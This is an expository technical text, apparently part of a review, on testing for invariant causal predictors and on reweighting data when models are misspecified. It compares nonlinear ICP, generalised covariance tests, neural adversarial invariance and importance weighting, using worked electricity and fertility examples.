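The test still requires noise of the same size at every input. Suppose the noise in electricity use has a standard deviation of 0.5 on cool days and 1 on hot days, and 20% of days are hot in one city and 60% in another. Even if the model equals m exactly, the residual variance is 0.4 in the first city and 0.7 in the second, so with enough data the test rejects the true cause.

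An alternative, invariant conditional quantile prediction, avoids this problem. It uses the pooled data to estimate the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of Y at each value of the inputs. For each quantile and each environment, it compares the share of outcomes above the predicted quantile inside that environment with the share outside it. It then uses Fisher's exact test to check whether the two shares differ by more than chance, and again corrects the smallest p-value for the number of tests. In the example, 10% of outcomes exceed the 90% quantile on both cool and hot days, so the share is 10% in both cities.

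Both tests average over the inputs, so they can miss a real change. Suppose the slope of Y on X is 2 in one environment and −1 in the other, while the noise and the distribution of X are the same in both, with X symmetric around zero. The pooled fit has slope 0.5. The residuals are 1.5X plus noise in one environment and −1.5X plus noise in the other, which have identical distributions. Heinze-Deml and colleagues give a similar example for the residual test. They note that checking each environment's residuals for correlation with the inputs would reveal the change.

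### Error rates and power in simulations

Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared 22 methods on 27,478 simulated datasets. Each dataset had six variables in a fixed causal graph, between 100 and 5,000 cases, and three environments, two of which included interventions. The relations between variables were linear, bent at zero, shaped like a square root, or sinusoidal. In each simulation, a randomly chosen variable was the outcome.

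On average, each version of nonlinear ICP returned a false cause in at most about 5% of datasets, as intended. Linear ICP also met this target, but it usually returned the empty set.

Power was much lower. Heinze-Deml and colleagues measure it as the number of inputs shared by the output and the true set, divided by the number in either. Most tests averaged about 0.4, but that average includes outcomes with no causes, for which an empty output scores 1. The best tests scored about a third for one outcome with a single cause and about a tenth for the outcome with three causes. With three causes, a subset of them often passes too, and the intersection then excludes every cause missing from that subset.

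Invalid tests can still produce few false claims, because wrongly rejecting the true set can leave the output empty, and an empty output makes no false claim. There is a sign of this in the simulations, where power for the outcome with a single cause fell when the sample grew from 2,000 to 5,000 cases. Heinze-Deml and colleagues attribute the drop to a slight bias in the fitted curves, which became statistically significant in the larger sample.

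The choice of flexible model also matters. In a worked example with three variables, the Wilcoxon and Levene tests accepted the true cause when the residuals came from a GAM but rejected every set when the residuals came from a random forest.

When linearity is uncertain, Heinze-Deml and colleagues suggest that an analyst might start with linear ICP and switch to a nonlinear version if, for example, the linear test rejects every set. This would not help with the transformers, because the linear test accepts a set there, so the analyst would have no reason to switch.

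### Child mortality and fertility

The main application uses United Nations data on fertility rates by country and year. The nine candidate causes are infant mortality, under-five mortality, education spending, exports, imports, GDP per capita, GDP growth, the female share in primary education and the urban share of the population. The environments are six continents, with North and South America counted separately. Using continents as environments assumes that a country's continent affects fertility only through the measured candidate causes, which Heinze-Deml and colleagues acknowledge is debatable.

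With the quantile test at the 10% level, three sets passed:

- under-five mortality alone
- infant mortality, imports and urban population
- infant mortality, education spending, exports and GDP per capita

No input appears in all three sets, so ICP returns the empty set. But every set contains either infant or under-five mortality, which are so highly correlated that one can often replace the other.

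Heinze-Deml and colleagues therefore also report "defining sets". A defining set has at least one input in common with every accepted set, and no smaller subset of it does. If the test is valid, the true set is accepted with probability at least 90%, and in that case every defining set contains a true cause. The most informative of the seven defining sets here is the pair of infant and under-five mortality, which means at least one of the two is a cause. Each of the other six combines under-five mortality with two other inputs, such as GDP per capita and urban population.

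The predicted effects of an intervention follow the same pattern. If only one of the mortality rates changes from Nigeria's 1993 figures, the accepted models predict no consistent effect on fertility, because some of them leave that rate out. If both rates rise together, every accepted model predicts higher fertility.

To check the method's intervals, Heinze-Deml and colleagues left out one continent at a time and fitted the models to the other five. They then predicted the change in the logarithm of the fertility rate from 1973 to 2008 for each country on the omitted continent. The table shows how often the intervals contained the actual change.

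| Intended coverage | 95% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear ICP | 99% | 95% | 88% | 58% |
| Random forest on all nine inputs | 76% | 71% | 61% | 32% |
| Average change on the other continents | 95% | 88% | 68% | 36% |

The random forest's intervals were much too narrow. The nonlinear ICP intervals contained the truth slightly more often than intended, but they are wide because each one combines the intervals from all the accepted models. A wide interval is more likely to contain the truth whether or not the model's inputs are causes. Intervals based on the average change on other continents, which use no inputs, also reached the intended 95%. The table therefore supports the claim that the ICP intervals are wide enough more strongly than the claim that child mortality affects fertility.

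### Why no test works for every curve

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove a limit on all tests of this kind. If a test rejects a true hypothesis of conditional independence at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution of the data, then it also rejects every false hypothesis at most 5% of the time, at any sample size. It therefore detects dependence no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random 5% of the time. The result also covers comparisons of Y between environments, as long as the inputs are continuous.

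The proof works by hiding one variable in the distant digits of another. Suppose mean electricity use at temperature x is m_A(x) in one city and m_B(x) in another, and the two functions differ. We can change the tenth decimal place of every temperature so that it is even in the first city and odd in the second. Let m(x) equal m_A(x) when that digit is even and m_B(x) when it is odd. Both cities now follow the same function m, so invariance holds, but the data are almost identical to the original data, where it did not. A test that detects the original difference will therefore usually reject invariance in the altered data too. Some tests might be sensitive to such tiny changes, so the full proof covers many ways of hiding the variable and shows that at least one of them works.

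If the predictor class contained every function, it would contain this jagged m, and no difference between the cities could be evidence that the mechanism changed. A useful test therefore has to rule out some functions, and it can fail if the true mechanism is one of them. For electricity use, it is reasonable to rule out a dependence on the tenth decimal place, but we cannot justify that choice from the data.

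The limit does not apply if the inputs take only a few values. For example, if smoking is the only input, one can compare hospitals separately among smokers and among non-smokers.

### Small errors in a flexible fit

Less extreme functions can cause false rejections too, because a fitted curve always differs somewhat from m. Suppose these errors make the average residuals in two cities differ by 0.05, and the noise variance is 0.5. With n cases in each city, the standard error of the difference is 1/√n. A two-sided test at the 5% level would reject the true cause about 8% of the time with 100 cases per city, 61% with 2,000 and 94% with 5,000.

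The error of a flexible method shrinks as the sample grows, but often too slowly. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning*, give the best achievable rate for a broad class of functions as

$$n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+1)},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here α is the smoothness of the hardest component of the function (roughly, its number of derivatives) divided by the number of inputs in that component. For a curve in one input with two derivatives, the rate is n^(−2/5). For a function that combines four inputs, it is n^(−1/4). Sampling error shrinks faster, like n^(−1/2). If the difference in average residuals shrinks only as fast as the fitting error, it eventually exceeds the sampling error, and more inputs make this worse.

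Shah and Peters propose a test that is less sensitive to such errors, the generalised covariance measure. To compare two environments, it regresses both Y and the environment label on the inputs, multiplies the two residuals for each case, and tests whether the products average zero. An error in one regression matters mainly where the other regression is also wrong. Under mild further conditions, the test is valid if both errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4). The one-input curve meets this requirement, but the four-input function just misses it if both regressions are equally hard.

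Shah and Peters also show how their own test can fail. They simulated two variables that each depend on a third, Z, through the curve exp(−z²/2) sin(*a*z), with independent noise. The two are therefore independent given Z, but as *a* increases, the curve oscillates faster and becomes harder to estimate. For each sample size of 100, 1,000 and 10,000, they found a value of *a* at which the test, using boosted trees for the regressions, rejected the true hypothesis of conditional independence too often.

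### A separate line in each environment

Mey and Castro's method avoids estimating a curve by fitting a separate line in each environment. It assumes that the relation is linear within each environment and that the noise has the same distribution in all of them. Under these assumptions and some conditions on how the other variables arise, they prove that any set that lacks a true cause violates the hypothesis, except at coincidental values of the slopes and noise variances. Their practical test also assumes normal noise.

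A curved relation approximately satisfies the linearity assumption if each environment covers only a short stretch of the curve. In the electricity example, the misfit of the local line adds 0.5σ⁴ to the residual variance, where σ is the standard deviation of temperature. Halving σ therefore reduces this added variance by a factor of 16. Mey and Castro apply this idea to a nonlinear dynamical system by using short time intervals as environments.

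The drawback is that an accepted set is no longer evidence of a stable mechanism. In one of Mey and Castro's examples, poor health care in some countries makes a disease more likely at the same level of the risk factors. Their method can still be used to look for the causes of the disease, but it does not show whether slopes differ because health care differs or because the lines were fitted to different parts of one curve.

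### Invariant least squares and its neural successor

Fan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares*, keep the linear predictor but use a stricter penalty than IRMv1:

$$\min_\beta\ \sum_e \mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y-\beta^\top X)^2\big] + \gamma \sum_{j:\,\beta_j \ne 0}\ \sum_e \Big(\mathbb{E}_e\big[(Y-\beta^\top X)\,X_j\big]\Big)^2.$$

The penalty is zero only if the errors are uncorrelated with every input in the predictor, in every environment. Under IRMv1, by contrast, correlations with different inputs can cancel.

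Fan and colleagues assume that the mean of Y is linear in its causes. They note that their main results also hold under a weaker condition, that the best linear predictor based on the causes is the same everywhere. The three cities violate even this condition. In the transformer example, the method selects the wrong equation, X₁ + 0.5X₂, for every γ, because it has the lowest risk of any linear predictor and zero penalty.

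The neural successor, by Gu and colleagues, replaces the fixed correlations with a search for any pattern in the errors. For each environment, a second function f_e, the tester, uses the same inputs as the predictor g and tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_e\Big[(Y - g(X))\,f_e(X) - \tfrac{1}{2} f_e(X)^2\Big].$$

Let r(x) be the average error of g at inputs x in that environment. The expression reaches its maximum, half the average of r², when f_e equals r. With an unrestricted tester, the penalty is therefore half the mean squared distance between g and that environment's mean of Y given x.

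The method uses one function class for the predictor and another for the tester. If both are linear, the method assumes that the same line is best in every environment. A linear predictor with neural testers requires the causal mean to be exactly linear, which is a stronger assumption. When it holds, even one environment can sometimes identify the causes. But if the causal mean is curved, the testers can detect the curvature within a single city. In the first city, the best line has no penalty under linear testers but a penalty of 0.0625 under unrestricted ones. A more flexible tester therefore increases the penalty for misspecification unless the predictor also becomes more flexible.

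Gu and colleagues recommend neural networks for both roles and call this version FAIR-NN. It makes no assumption about the shape of m, but the networks must still approximate m well. The error bound in their main theorem includes the approximation error for m and a sampling error that grows with the size of the network. If these errors are too large relative to the differences between environments, the bound also includes γ times the sum of the sampling error and the worst approximation error over all sets of inputs and all environments. Gu and colleagues suggest a γ of about 36 for finding causes, so a modest misfit can loosen the bound considerably.

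One test of the method used a real device, a tunnel in which light passes through two rotating polarizers. The task was to find which of eleven candidate variables cause an infrared sensor's reading. The five true causes were the red, green and blue intensities of the source and the angles of the two polarizers. The amount of light that passes depends on the squared cosine of the difference between the angles. The fully linear version of the method missed both angles, while FAIR-NN recovered all five causes. A linear model given the true causes had an R² (the share of variance explained) only 0.04 below a network's 0.91, so an analyst who looked only at predictive accuracy could easily have judged the linear model good enough.

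Nonlinear ICP selected nothing in this experiment, which Gu and colleagues attribute partly to its conservatism. The design makes this outcome likely, because the second environment disturbed only other sensors, not the light source or the polarizers. The distribution of Y should therefore be the same in both environments, so the empty set passes the invariance test. For the same reason, the experiment does not test how the methods perform when the causal inputs shift.

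A sufficiently large class does not guarantee finding the right causes either. FAIR-NN looks for the invariant set that predicts best. In the transformer example, the set with both temperatures is invariant and has a risk of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for outdoor temperature alone. FAIR-NN would therefore include transformer temperature even if its networks fitted every curve perfectly. Gu and colleagues call the variables in such a set "pragmatic direct causes", which can include effects of Y that no environment has disturbed. Predictions from both temperatures remain reliable until something interferes with the transformers.

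### Large networks that act like small classes

A network with millions of parameters can still be misspecified, because training may reach only a small part of what the network could represent.

The clearest case is a pretrained network whose features stay frozen while training adjusts only a linear top layer. However large the network is, the predictor class then consists of linear combinations of those features. The theorem by Buja and colleagues on least-squares slopes applies with the features in place of the raw inputs, so if m is not linear in the features, the best top layer depends on the distribution of the inputs. If the frozen features encode temperature but no nonlinear function of it, the best top layers for the three cities have slopes 1, 2 and 3, as in the original example.

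Strong regularization can have a similar effect. Suppose the electricity model includes X², but training adds a penalty of 0.5 times the square of its coefficient to the mean squared error. This coefficient then shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25 in each of the three cities. The coefficient on X partly compensates for the missing curvature and becomes 1, 1.5 and 2 in the three cities, whereas the unpenalized fit gives 1 in all of them. The shrinkage is stronger when the inputs vary less. If the variance of temperature in a city is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the coefficient on X² falls to about 0.005, and the model is practically a straight line there. More data does not help as long as the penalty keeps the same weight relative to the average loss.

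A third case arises where data are scarce. In the coolest city, only about 2 days in 1,000 have a temperature above 2, while half the days in the hottest city do. A network trained on the coolest city's data therefore has almost no information about the curve above 2. If it uses rectified linear units, its output is piecewise linear and continues as a straight line beyond the last bend. If it has learned m perfectly up to a temperature of 2 and then continues with the slope it has there, it predicts 7 at a temperature of 3, where m is 7.5. A network trained on the hottest city's data could fit the curve well above 2 but would have few cool days to learn from. The two networks could then disagree at both low and high temperatures even though m is the same in both cities. In their condition for identifying the causes, Gu and colleagues count a difference between environments only at inputs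 that occur in both.

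## Weighting the data so that environments are compared at the same inputs

The other fix keeps the predictor class small and weights the data. Straight lines fitted to two cities differ because the cities have different distributions of temperature, so an analyst can weight the days to make those distributions match. The best line is then the same in both cities, even if it fits badly. But the weights have to depend on the causal inputs, which the analyst may not know, and when the weights are extreme, only a small part of the data influences the fit.

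### Fitting one city's line with another city's data

Suppose we have outcomes from a source environment but want the best line for a target environment, where we know only the inputs. The density ratio

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{source}}(x)}$$

is large where the target has many cases and the source has few. If the distribution of Y given X is the same in both environments, then

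$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}\big[w(X)(Y-f(X))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big],$$

because the source density cancels. Minimizing the weighted loss therefore gives the best-in-class predictor for the target. From the coolest city (mean temperature 0) to the second city (mean 1), the ratio is e^(2x−1). A day at temperature 0 gets a weight of 0.37 and a day at 2 gets a weight of 20. With unlimited data, the weighted slope in the coolest city is 2, exactly the second city's own slope.

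Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that this ratio is the best weight in large samples if the model is misspecified, and that equal weights are best if the model is correct. For moderate samples the best choice lies between the two, and Shimodaira derived an information criterion for selecting it.

A compromise is needed because uneven weights increase the variance of the estimates. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is to scale the weights to average one, then divide the number of cases by the average squared weight. The table shows this for 1,000 days from the coolest city. Each weight is the ratio raised to a power between 0 and 1, which is one possible compromise.

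| Power of the ratio | Slope with unlimited data | Equivalent number of unweighted days | Risk of that line in the second city |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.375 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 607 | 0.766 |
| 1 | 2 | 135 | 0.625 |

Making half the adjustment removes four fifths of the excess risk and keeps most of the data. For the hottest city, whose mean is 2, the average squared weight is about 2,980, so the same 1,000 days have an effective sample size of less than one.

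If the class includes X², weighting doesn't help, and in large samples it multiplies the excess risk from estimation error in the second city by 7.4. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) prove that for a broad range of correctly specified models, no method improves on unweighted maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor. With normal noise of constant variance, maximum likelihood for the mean is least squares. They argue that large modern models are approximately correct, so weighting should not be the default. That argument is weaker for a large network with frozen features or strong regularization, because such a network can behave like a small class.

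Ge and colleagues also prove that weighted maximum likelihood has the best possible worst-case error, up to a constant, under certain kinds of misspecification. This result requires a bounded density ratio, but the ratio e^(2x−1) grows without limit, so the result does not cover even the first two cities.

In practice, the analyst must also estimate the density ratio. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) proposes a correction meant to tolerate errors in that estimate. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) builds a confidence region for the whole regression function, using weights truncated to limit the influence of any one case.

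### Weighting each environment by the other's inputs

An invariance method has no single target. It needs to compare a predictor's errors in two training environments at the same causal inputs. Wong and colleagues do this by weighting each case in environment i by the density of its causal inputs in environment j:

$$R^{i,j}(f) = \mathbb{E}_i\big[p_j(X_C)\,(Y-f(X))^2\big].$$

They call a predictor weighted risk invariant if R^{i,j}(f) = R^{j,i}(f) for every pair of environments.

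To see why this holds for a predictor that uses only causal inputs, fix those inputs at x. The noise variance v(x) and the squared gap between m(x) and f(x) are then the same in every environment. Averaging their sum over the cases in environment i gives

$$R^{i,j}(f) = \int p_i(x)\,p_j(x)\,\big[v(x) + (m(x)-f(x))^2\big]\,dx.$$

Swapping i and j changes only the order of the two densities, so the weighted risks are equal for every function of the causal inputs, even a poorly fitting line such as 10 − 3X. This holds even if the class does not contain m and the noise is not constant. If f also uses a spurious feature, the expected error at x depends on how that feature arises in each environment, so the two weighted risks generally differ.

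The training objective is the sum of the ordinary risks plus λ times the squared differences between the weighted risks. With equal weights, it would be essentially V-REx.

The table below uses the two cities whose temperatures have mean 0 and variances 0.5 and 1.5, with the noisier meter in the first city. The last column shows each weighted risk divided by the total weight, which makes it an average loss.

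| Predictor | Ordinary risks | Average losses after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + X | 0.69 and 1.69 | 0.67 and 0.67 |
| 0.13 + 0.74S | 0.63 and 0.49 | 0.62 and 0.35 |

V-REx penalizes the temperature line more heavily than the meter line, and weighting reverses this. Weighting also penalizes lines that use both inputs. For a predictor a + bX + cS, the average losses after weighting differ between environments by 0.5c², which is zero only if the predictor doesn't use the meter. The penalty is zero for every line in temperature alone, so the method chooses among them by ordinary risk and keeps the pooled line, 0.5 + X. V-REx with a large penalty would instead raise the intercept towards 1.5.

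The same calculation works for the two cities with mean temperatures 0 and 1. An exact weighted constraint keeps the pooled line 0.25 + 1.5X, with a risk of 0.75, whereas exact linear IRM returned a predictor close to zero. But weighting does not make the line fit the curve well. In the hottest city, its risk is 2.75, compared with 0.625 for the local line.

The penalty must also be large enough to change which line is chosen. In the table's example, the meter line has the lower objective until λ reaches about 200, counting the pair of cities once. That threshold depends on the units, since measuring temperature in tenths of a degree would reduce every density tenfold and the penalty a hundredfold. Wong and colleagues report that the size of the penalty varied considerably in practice, which made λ hard to choose. They restricted the estimated densities to a preset range.

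### What the weights require

Equal weighted risks do not prove that a predictor is causal. Weights of zero, for example, would make any two risks equal. Wong and colleagues prove that the condition excludes spurious features when Y is linear in its causes, the predictor is linear, and each spurious feature is a multiple of Y plus noise. They also require that the environments outnumber the spurious features and vary sufficiently. The theorem therefore does not cover misspecified models, which are the reason to consider weighting here.

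In the electricity example, the condition excludes the meter because the two cities' meters differ only in their noise. Suppose instead that the meters are equally noisy, but those in the second city read one unit too high. A predictor with weight c on the meter can satisfy the condition if, on average over the weighted days, it predicts c/2 too little in the first city and c/2 too much in the second, because its average squared error is then the same in both cities.

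A harder problem is that the weights depend on the causal inputs, which the method is supposed to find. Matching the distribution of all the inputs instead can create a difference in a relation that is the same in both environments. Suppose the same meters have a noise variance of 0.5 in both cities, and the first city's days are weighted so that temperature and meter reading have the same joint distribution as in the second city. At each temperature, this gives more weight to days with high readings, and many of those readings are high because electricity use was high. After weighting, average use in the first city is 0.5 above m(x) at every temperature, while in the second city it is still m(x).

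Wong and colleagues instead learn the features and their densities together. They update the predictor with the densities fixed, then update a density model for each environment with the predictor fixed, and repeat. An extra term discourages densities near zero, which would satisfy the condition trivially. Wong and colleagues don't guarantee that this procedure converges, but in a simulation with one causal and one spurious feature, where they could compute the exact joint densities, the weight on the spurious feature fell to zero from both starting points they tried. The simulation doesn't test the method on high-dimensional densities, which are much harder to estimate.

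The environments must also overlap. If no day in one city is as warm as any day in the other, both weighted risks are zero for every predictor, and the choice of predictor depends only on ordinary training. Weighting by densities makes better use of partial overlap than weighting by density ratios, which is one reason Wong and colleagues prefer it. By the same rule of thumb as before, 1,000 days in the coolest city count as about 620 when weighted by the second city's density, compared with 135 when weighted by the ratio. With the hottest city in place of the second, the figures are about 228 and less than one. The density weights achieve this by emphasizing temperatures between the two means, so the comparison provides little information about the coldest days in one city or the hottest in the other.

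### Coloured digits and real images

Wong and colleagues tested the method on the full images of their Colored MNIST variant. They flipped 5% of the labels for the digits 0, 1, 5 and 6, and 25% for the other digits. As in the original, colour predicts the label well in training but is misleading in the test environment. In a second version, they also varied the mix of digits across environments, placing 65% of the images of 0, 1, 5 and 6 in the first training environment, 5% in the second and 30% in the test environment.

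| Method | Test accuracy without digit shift | Test accuracy with digit shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 53.8% | 51.1% |
| IRM | 67.2% | 61.3% |
| V-REx | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Weighted risk invariance | 75.1% | 74.7% |

These are averages over five runs, with standard errors of up to 4.7 points. A model that read every digit correctly and ignored colour would score about 83% without the shift and 82% with it. The shift lowered V-REx's accuracy by 9 points and IRM's by 6, but barely affected the weighted method. For all methods, Wong and colleagues chose among trained models using validation data from the test environment. An analyst facing a new environment would not have that data.

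The experiment does not isolate misspecification. Label noise varied by digit, which alone can mislead V-REx when the mix of digits shifts, and the neural networks were flexible enough to recognize the digits well. In the formula for the weighted risk, unequal noise enters through v(x) and misfit through the squared gap. Weighting cancels both in the same way, so the result is encouraging for misspecified models, but a direct test would hold the noise constant across digits and restrict the model class.

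The learned densities were also rough. Wong and colleagues used them to detect digits that had been flipped into shapes absent from training, and the AUC was 0.595, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The other methods' confidence scores did slightly worse, with AUCs of 0.525 to 0.565.

On DomainBed, a suite of image benchmarks, the differences were small. Average accuracy over five datasets was 62.5% for the weighted method, 62.0% for ordinary training, 61.0% for V-REx and 60.1% for IRM. V-REx and IRM scored lower mostly because of one dataset, DomainNet. Two methods with no causal motivation scored 62.6% and 62.5%. Every method used features from a network already trained in the ordinary way, so these scores compare only what each method does with those features. Nobody knows whether, or how much, the causal inputs shift in these datasets.

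### Making the inputs independent

A line of work called stable learning weights a single training dataset, without environment labels. The weights try to stop a misspecified linear model from using one input as a substitute for a nonlinear term the model lacks.

Suppose the coolest city also records weather complaints, V, which are common on both very cold and very hot days, with V = X² + ν, where ν is independent noise with variance 0.5. Complaints do not affect electricity use, but they are correlated with the squared term the model omits, so the best linear predictor gives them a coefficient of 0.25. That predictor would do worse in a city where people complain for other reasons. Kuang, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Stable Prediction with Model Misspecification and Agnostic Distribution Shift*, derive this kind of bias and propose weights that make the inputs independent of one another.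 Once V is independent of X, it is uncorrelated with every function of X, including the omitted square, so its coefficient falls to zero.

In practice, Kuang and colleagues remove only the correlations between inputs. That would not be enough here. X and V are already uncorrelated, so equal weights satisfy the condition and the coefficient can stay at 0.25. They note that an analyst can add powers of the inputs. In *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* (2019), Shen, Cui and colleagues aim for full independence instead. They shuffle each column of the data separately, which keeps each input's distribution but makes the inputs independent of each other. They then train a classifier to distinguish shuffled rows from real ones, and give more weight to real rows that resemble shuffled ones.

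Shen and colleagues also show why misspecification can cause larger errors in the slopes when inputs are correlated. If the linear part of the model is wrong by at most δ at every input, the error in the slopes can be as large as δ/γ, where γ² is the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' covariance matrix. For two inputs with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, δ/γ is about 3.2δ, compared with δ if they are uncorrelated.

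Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) later analyzed these weights in *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*. They consider the smallest set of inputs that gives the same mean of Y as all the inputs together. With perfect weights and unlimited data, weighted least squares gives every input outside this set a coefficient of zero, even if m is curved. An input inside the set can occasionally get a coefficient of zero too, as temperature would in the city with a mean of −1, where the best slope is zero.

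The method is therefore better at selecting inputs than at estimating their effects. If the weights leave each city's temperature distribution unchanged, the three original cities still have slopes of 1, 2 and 3. In their simulations, Xu and colleagues used the weighted regression to choose five inputs and then trained a neural network on them.

The theory also assumes that the distribution of Y given all the inputs never changes, which rules out the more troublesome spurious features. In the transformer example, the linear equation in both temperatures holds exactly, so no weighting based only on the inputs can remove the false coefficient on transformer temperature.

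### Evidence and sample size

Kuang and colleagues simulated outcomes that depend linearly on the causal inputs plus a product of three of them, and fitted a model that omits the product. With 2,000 cases and 10 inputs, their weights reduced the total error in the spurious coefficients from 0.243 to 0.052. Across test environments, the average prediction error fell only from 0.486 to 0.476, but the standard deviation of the error fell from 0.058 to 0.010. With 40 inputs and the same number of cases, the total error in the spurious coefficients fell only from 0.661 to 0.606.

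When the test data resembled the training data, the weighted model predicted worse than ordinary regression, because the spurious inputs were still a useful substitute for the missing term. Kuang and colleagues found the same pattern in predicting particulate pollution from weather in ten American states. Their weighted model, trained on one state, did worse than the unweighted models in similar states and better in very different ones. Pollution sources also differ between states, so this comparison cannot separate a misfit from a real change in the relation.

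Shen and colleagues found that the benefit of weighting depends on sample size. With inputs correlated at 0.9, weighting increased the error in the coefficients from 3.24 to 3.42 with 500 cases, but reduced it from 3.17 to 2.76 with 10,000. However, their simulated misspecification was a linear combination of the inputs, so it resembles a missing curve less than the product in Kuang and colleagues' simulation does.

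Making inputs independent is most useful when they are strongly correlated, but that is also when it requires the most extreme weights. For two normal inputs, the average squared weight needed for full independence is 1.4 at a correlation of 0.4 and infinite at 0.5 or above. In practice, methods estimate smoother weights, which leave some dependence between the inputs. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (2022) tries to make the weights less extreme by alternating between weighting and selecting inputs, so that the weights do not also have to make the causal inputs independent of one another.

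### When a cause is missing

All these methods correct for the distribution of recorded inputs. In *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026) study a linear model in which a hidden variable, whose distribution differs between environments, affects both the inputs and Y. They point out that weighting by Shimodaira's density ratio does not correct the resulting change in the best linear predictor.

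Weighting by X cannot remove instability caused by a hidden confounder. Let X = Z + H and Y = X + H + noise, where H is hidden, Z has variance 1, and Z, H and the noise are independent normal variables with mean zero. If H has variance 1 in one environment and 3 in the other, the slopes of Y on X are 1.5 and 1.75, although the causal effect of X is 1 in both. The mean of Y given X is exactly linear in each environment, so no weighting of the values of X changes these slopes.

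## Telling a poor fit from a real change in actual data

Suppose an analyst fits a straight line in each of two cities and finds that electricity use rises by 1 unit per degree in one and by 2 in the other. Both cities may follow the same curve at different temperatures, so that the slopes differ only because straight lines fit the curve poorly. The mechanism may really differ, perhaps because people in the second city get cheap power and respond more strongly to heat. Or the data may omit a cause, such as air conditioning, that is more common in the second city. The last two explanations overlap, since one can often describe a changed mechanism as a missing cause that takes a different value in each environment. Even so, the remedies differ: a richer model or weights for a poor fit, a separate model in each city for a changed mechanism, and better records for a missing cause.

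### Following one coefficient along its range

Buja and colleagues call a quantity well-specified if it does not depend on the input distribution, and their diagnostic for this needs only one dataset. To check the coefficient of one input, the analyst refits the whole regression nine times, each time giving more weight to cases near a different decile of that input, from the 10th percentile to the 90th. The weights follow a normal curve centred on the decile, with the same standard deviation as the input. If the coefficient is well-specified, a plot of its nine values against the deciles is flat. Repeating the procedure on bootstrap samples, which draw cases at random with replacement from the original data, shows how much of the variation in the coefficient could be chance.

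In the coolest city, where temperature has mean 0 and variance 0.5, weighting around a centre ξ gives a normal distribution with mean ξ/2 and variance 0.25. The weighted slope is therefore 1 + ξ/2, which rises from 0.55 at the lowest centre to 1.45 at the highest, so an analyst can detect the curve with data from a single city.

Buja and colleagues applied the diagnostic to their data on homelessness in Los Angeles census tracts. The coefficient for the share of minority residents was negative when the weights favoured tracts with a low share and positive when they favoured tracts with a high share. An analyst who treated two such groups as separate environments could find slopes of opposite sign. The coefficients for median income and vacant housing also varied across the ranges of those variables, but the weighted estimates stayed further from zero than the unweighted ones, so they looked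 more significant. The coefficient for industrial property was the most stable, though it was not significantly different from zero.

A flat plot does not prove that the model is right. If Y is the product of two independent inputs with mean zero, the plots for both coefficients are flat at zero, although Y depends on both inputs. A sloping plot does not show why the coefficient moves. It may move because tracts with many minority residents differ from the others in ways that nobody recorded. Buja and colleagues use the plots mainly to learn how the model is misspecified.

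### Comparing two cities at the same temperatures

Finding a curve within each city does not prove that curvature explains why their slopes differ. To check, the analyst can weight each city's days by the other city's temperature density, which gives both cities the same temperature distribution, and then compare the slopes again. The weights favour days near a temperature of 1 in the coolest city and days near 0 in the second city, where the mean is 1. With the same normal curve as before, both weighted distributions have mean 0.5 and variance 0.25.

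The table applies them to three possible explanations. In the last row, each case is one household on one day. A household without air conditioning uses X units on average, and one with it uses X + X². If a share *a* of households has air conditioning, average use is X + *a*X², so the familiar curve, X + X²/2, describes a city where half the households have air conditioning.

| What is true | Slopes before weighting | Slopes at matched temperatures |
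|---|---|---|
| Both cities follow X + 0.5X² | 1 and 2 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| One city follows 0.25 + X, the other −0.25 + 2X | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
| Air conditioning in 20% and 50% of households | 1 and 2 | 1.2 and 1.5 |

You cannot tell these cases apart from the unweighted slopes. After weighting, the difference in slope between cities disappears if misfit was the only cause. In the first two rows, each weighted slope has a standard error of about 0.05 with 1,000 cases per city, so the contrast is easy to see. In the last row, misfit accounts for 0.7 of the original difference and the missing cause for the remaining 0.3.

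In Berk and colleagues' example, this would mean comparing the effect of education on income between men and women at the same levels of education. As before, the weights should depend only on causal inputs, and the two environments must overlap.

### Splitting a drop in performance

Other researchers start from a single model that works worse in a new environment. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) divide the increase in its loss into a part from shifted inputs and a part from a changed outcome given the inputs. Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's expected loss at inputs x in the training environment P and the target environment Q. Let S be a shared distribution concentrated on inputs that are common in both, with density proportional to pq/(p + q). The increase in loss is then

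$$\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big) + \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P] + \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big).$$

The middle term compares the two environments at the same inputs, and the outer terms measure the effect of moving between input distributions. To estimate averages over S, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict which environment a case came from. If both environments have the same number of cases, each case's weight is the predicted probability that it came from the other environment.

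They tested the method on census data, using random forests to predict who is employed. In one test they deliberately left out education and trained a model on data from West Virginia. Its accuracy fell from 70% there to 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated, and the middle term accounted for a substantial part of the drop. After they added education, a new model trained on West Virginia data was 70% accurate in Maryland.

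In another test, the training data covered only people aged 25 or under, and accuracy in the general population was 66%. The decomposition pointed mainly to inputs that were rare in training, and sampling people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When young people were merely over-represented, reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

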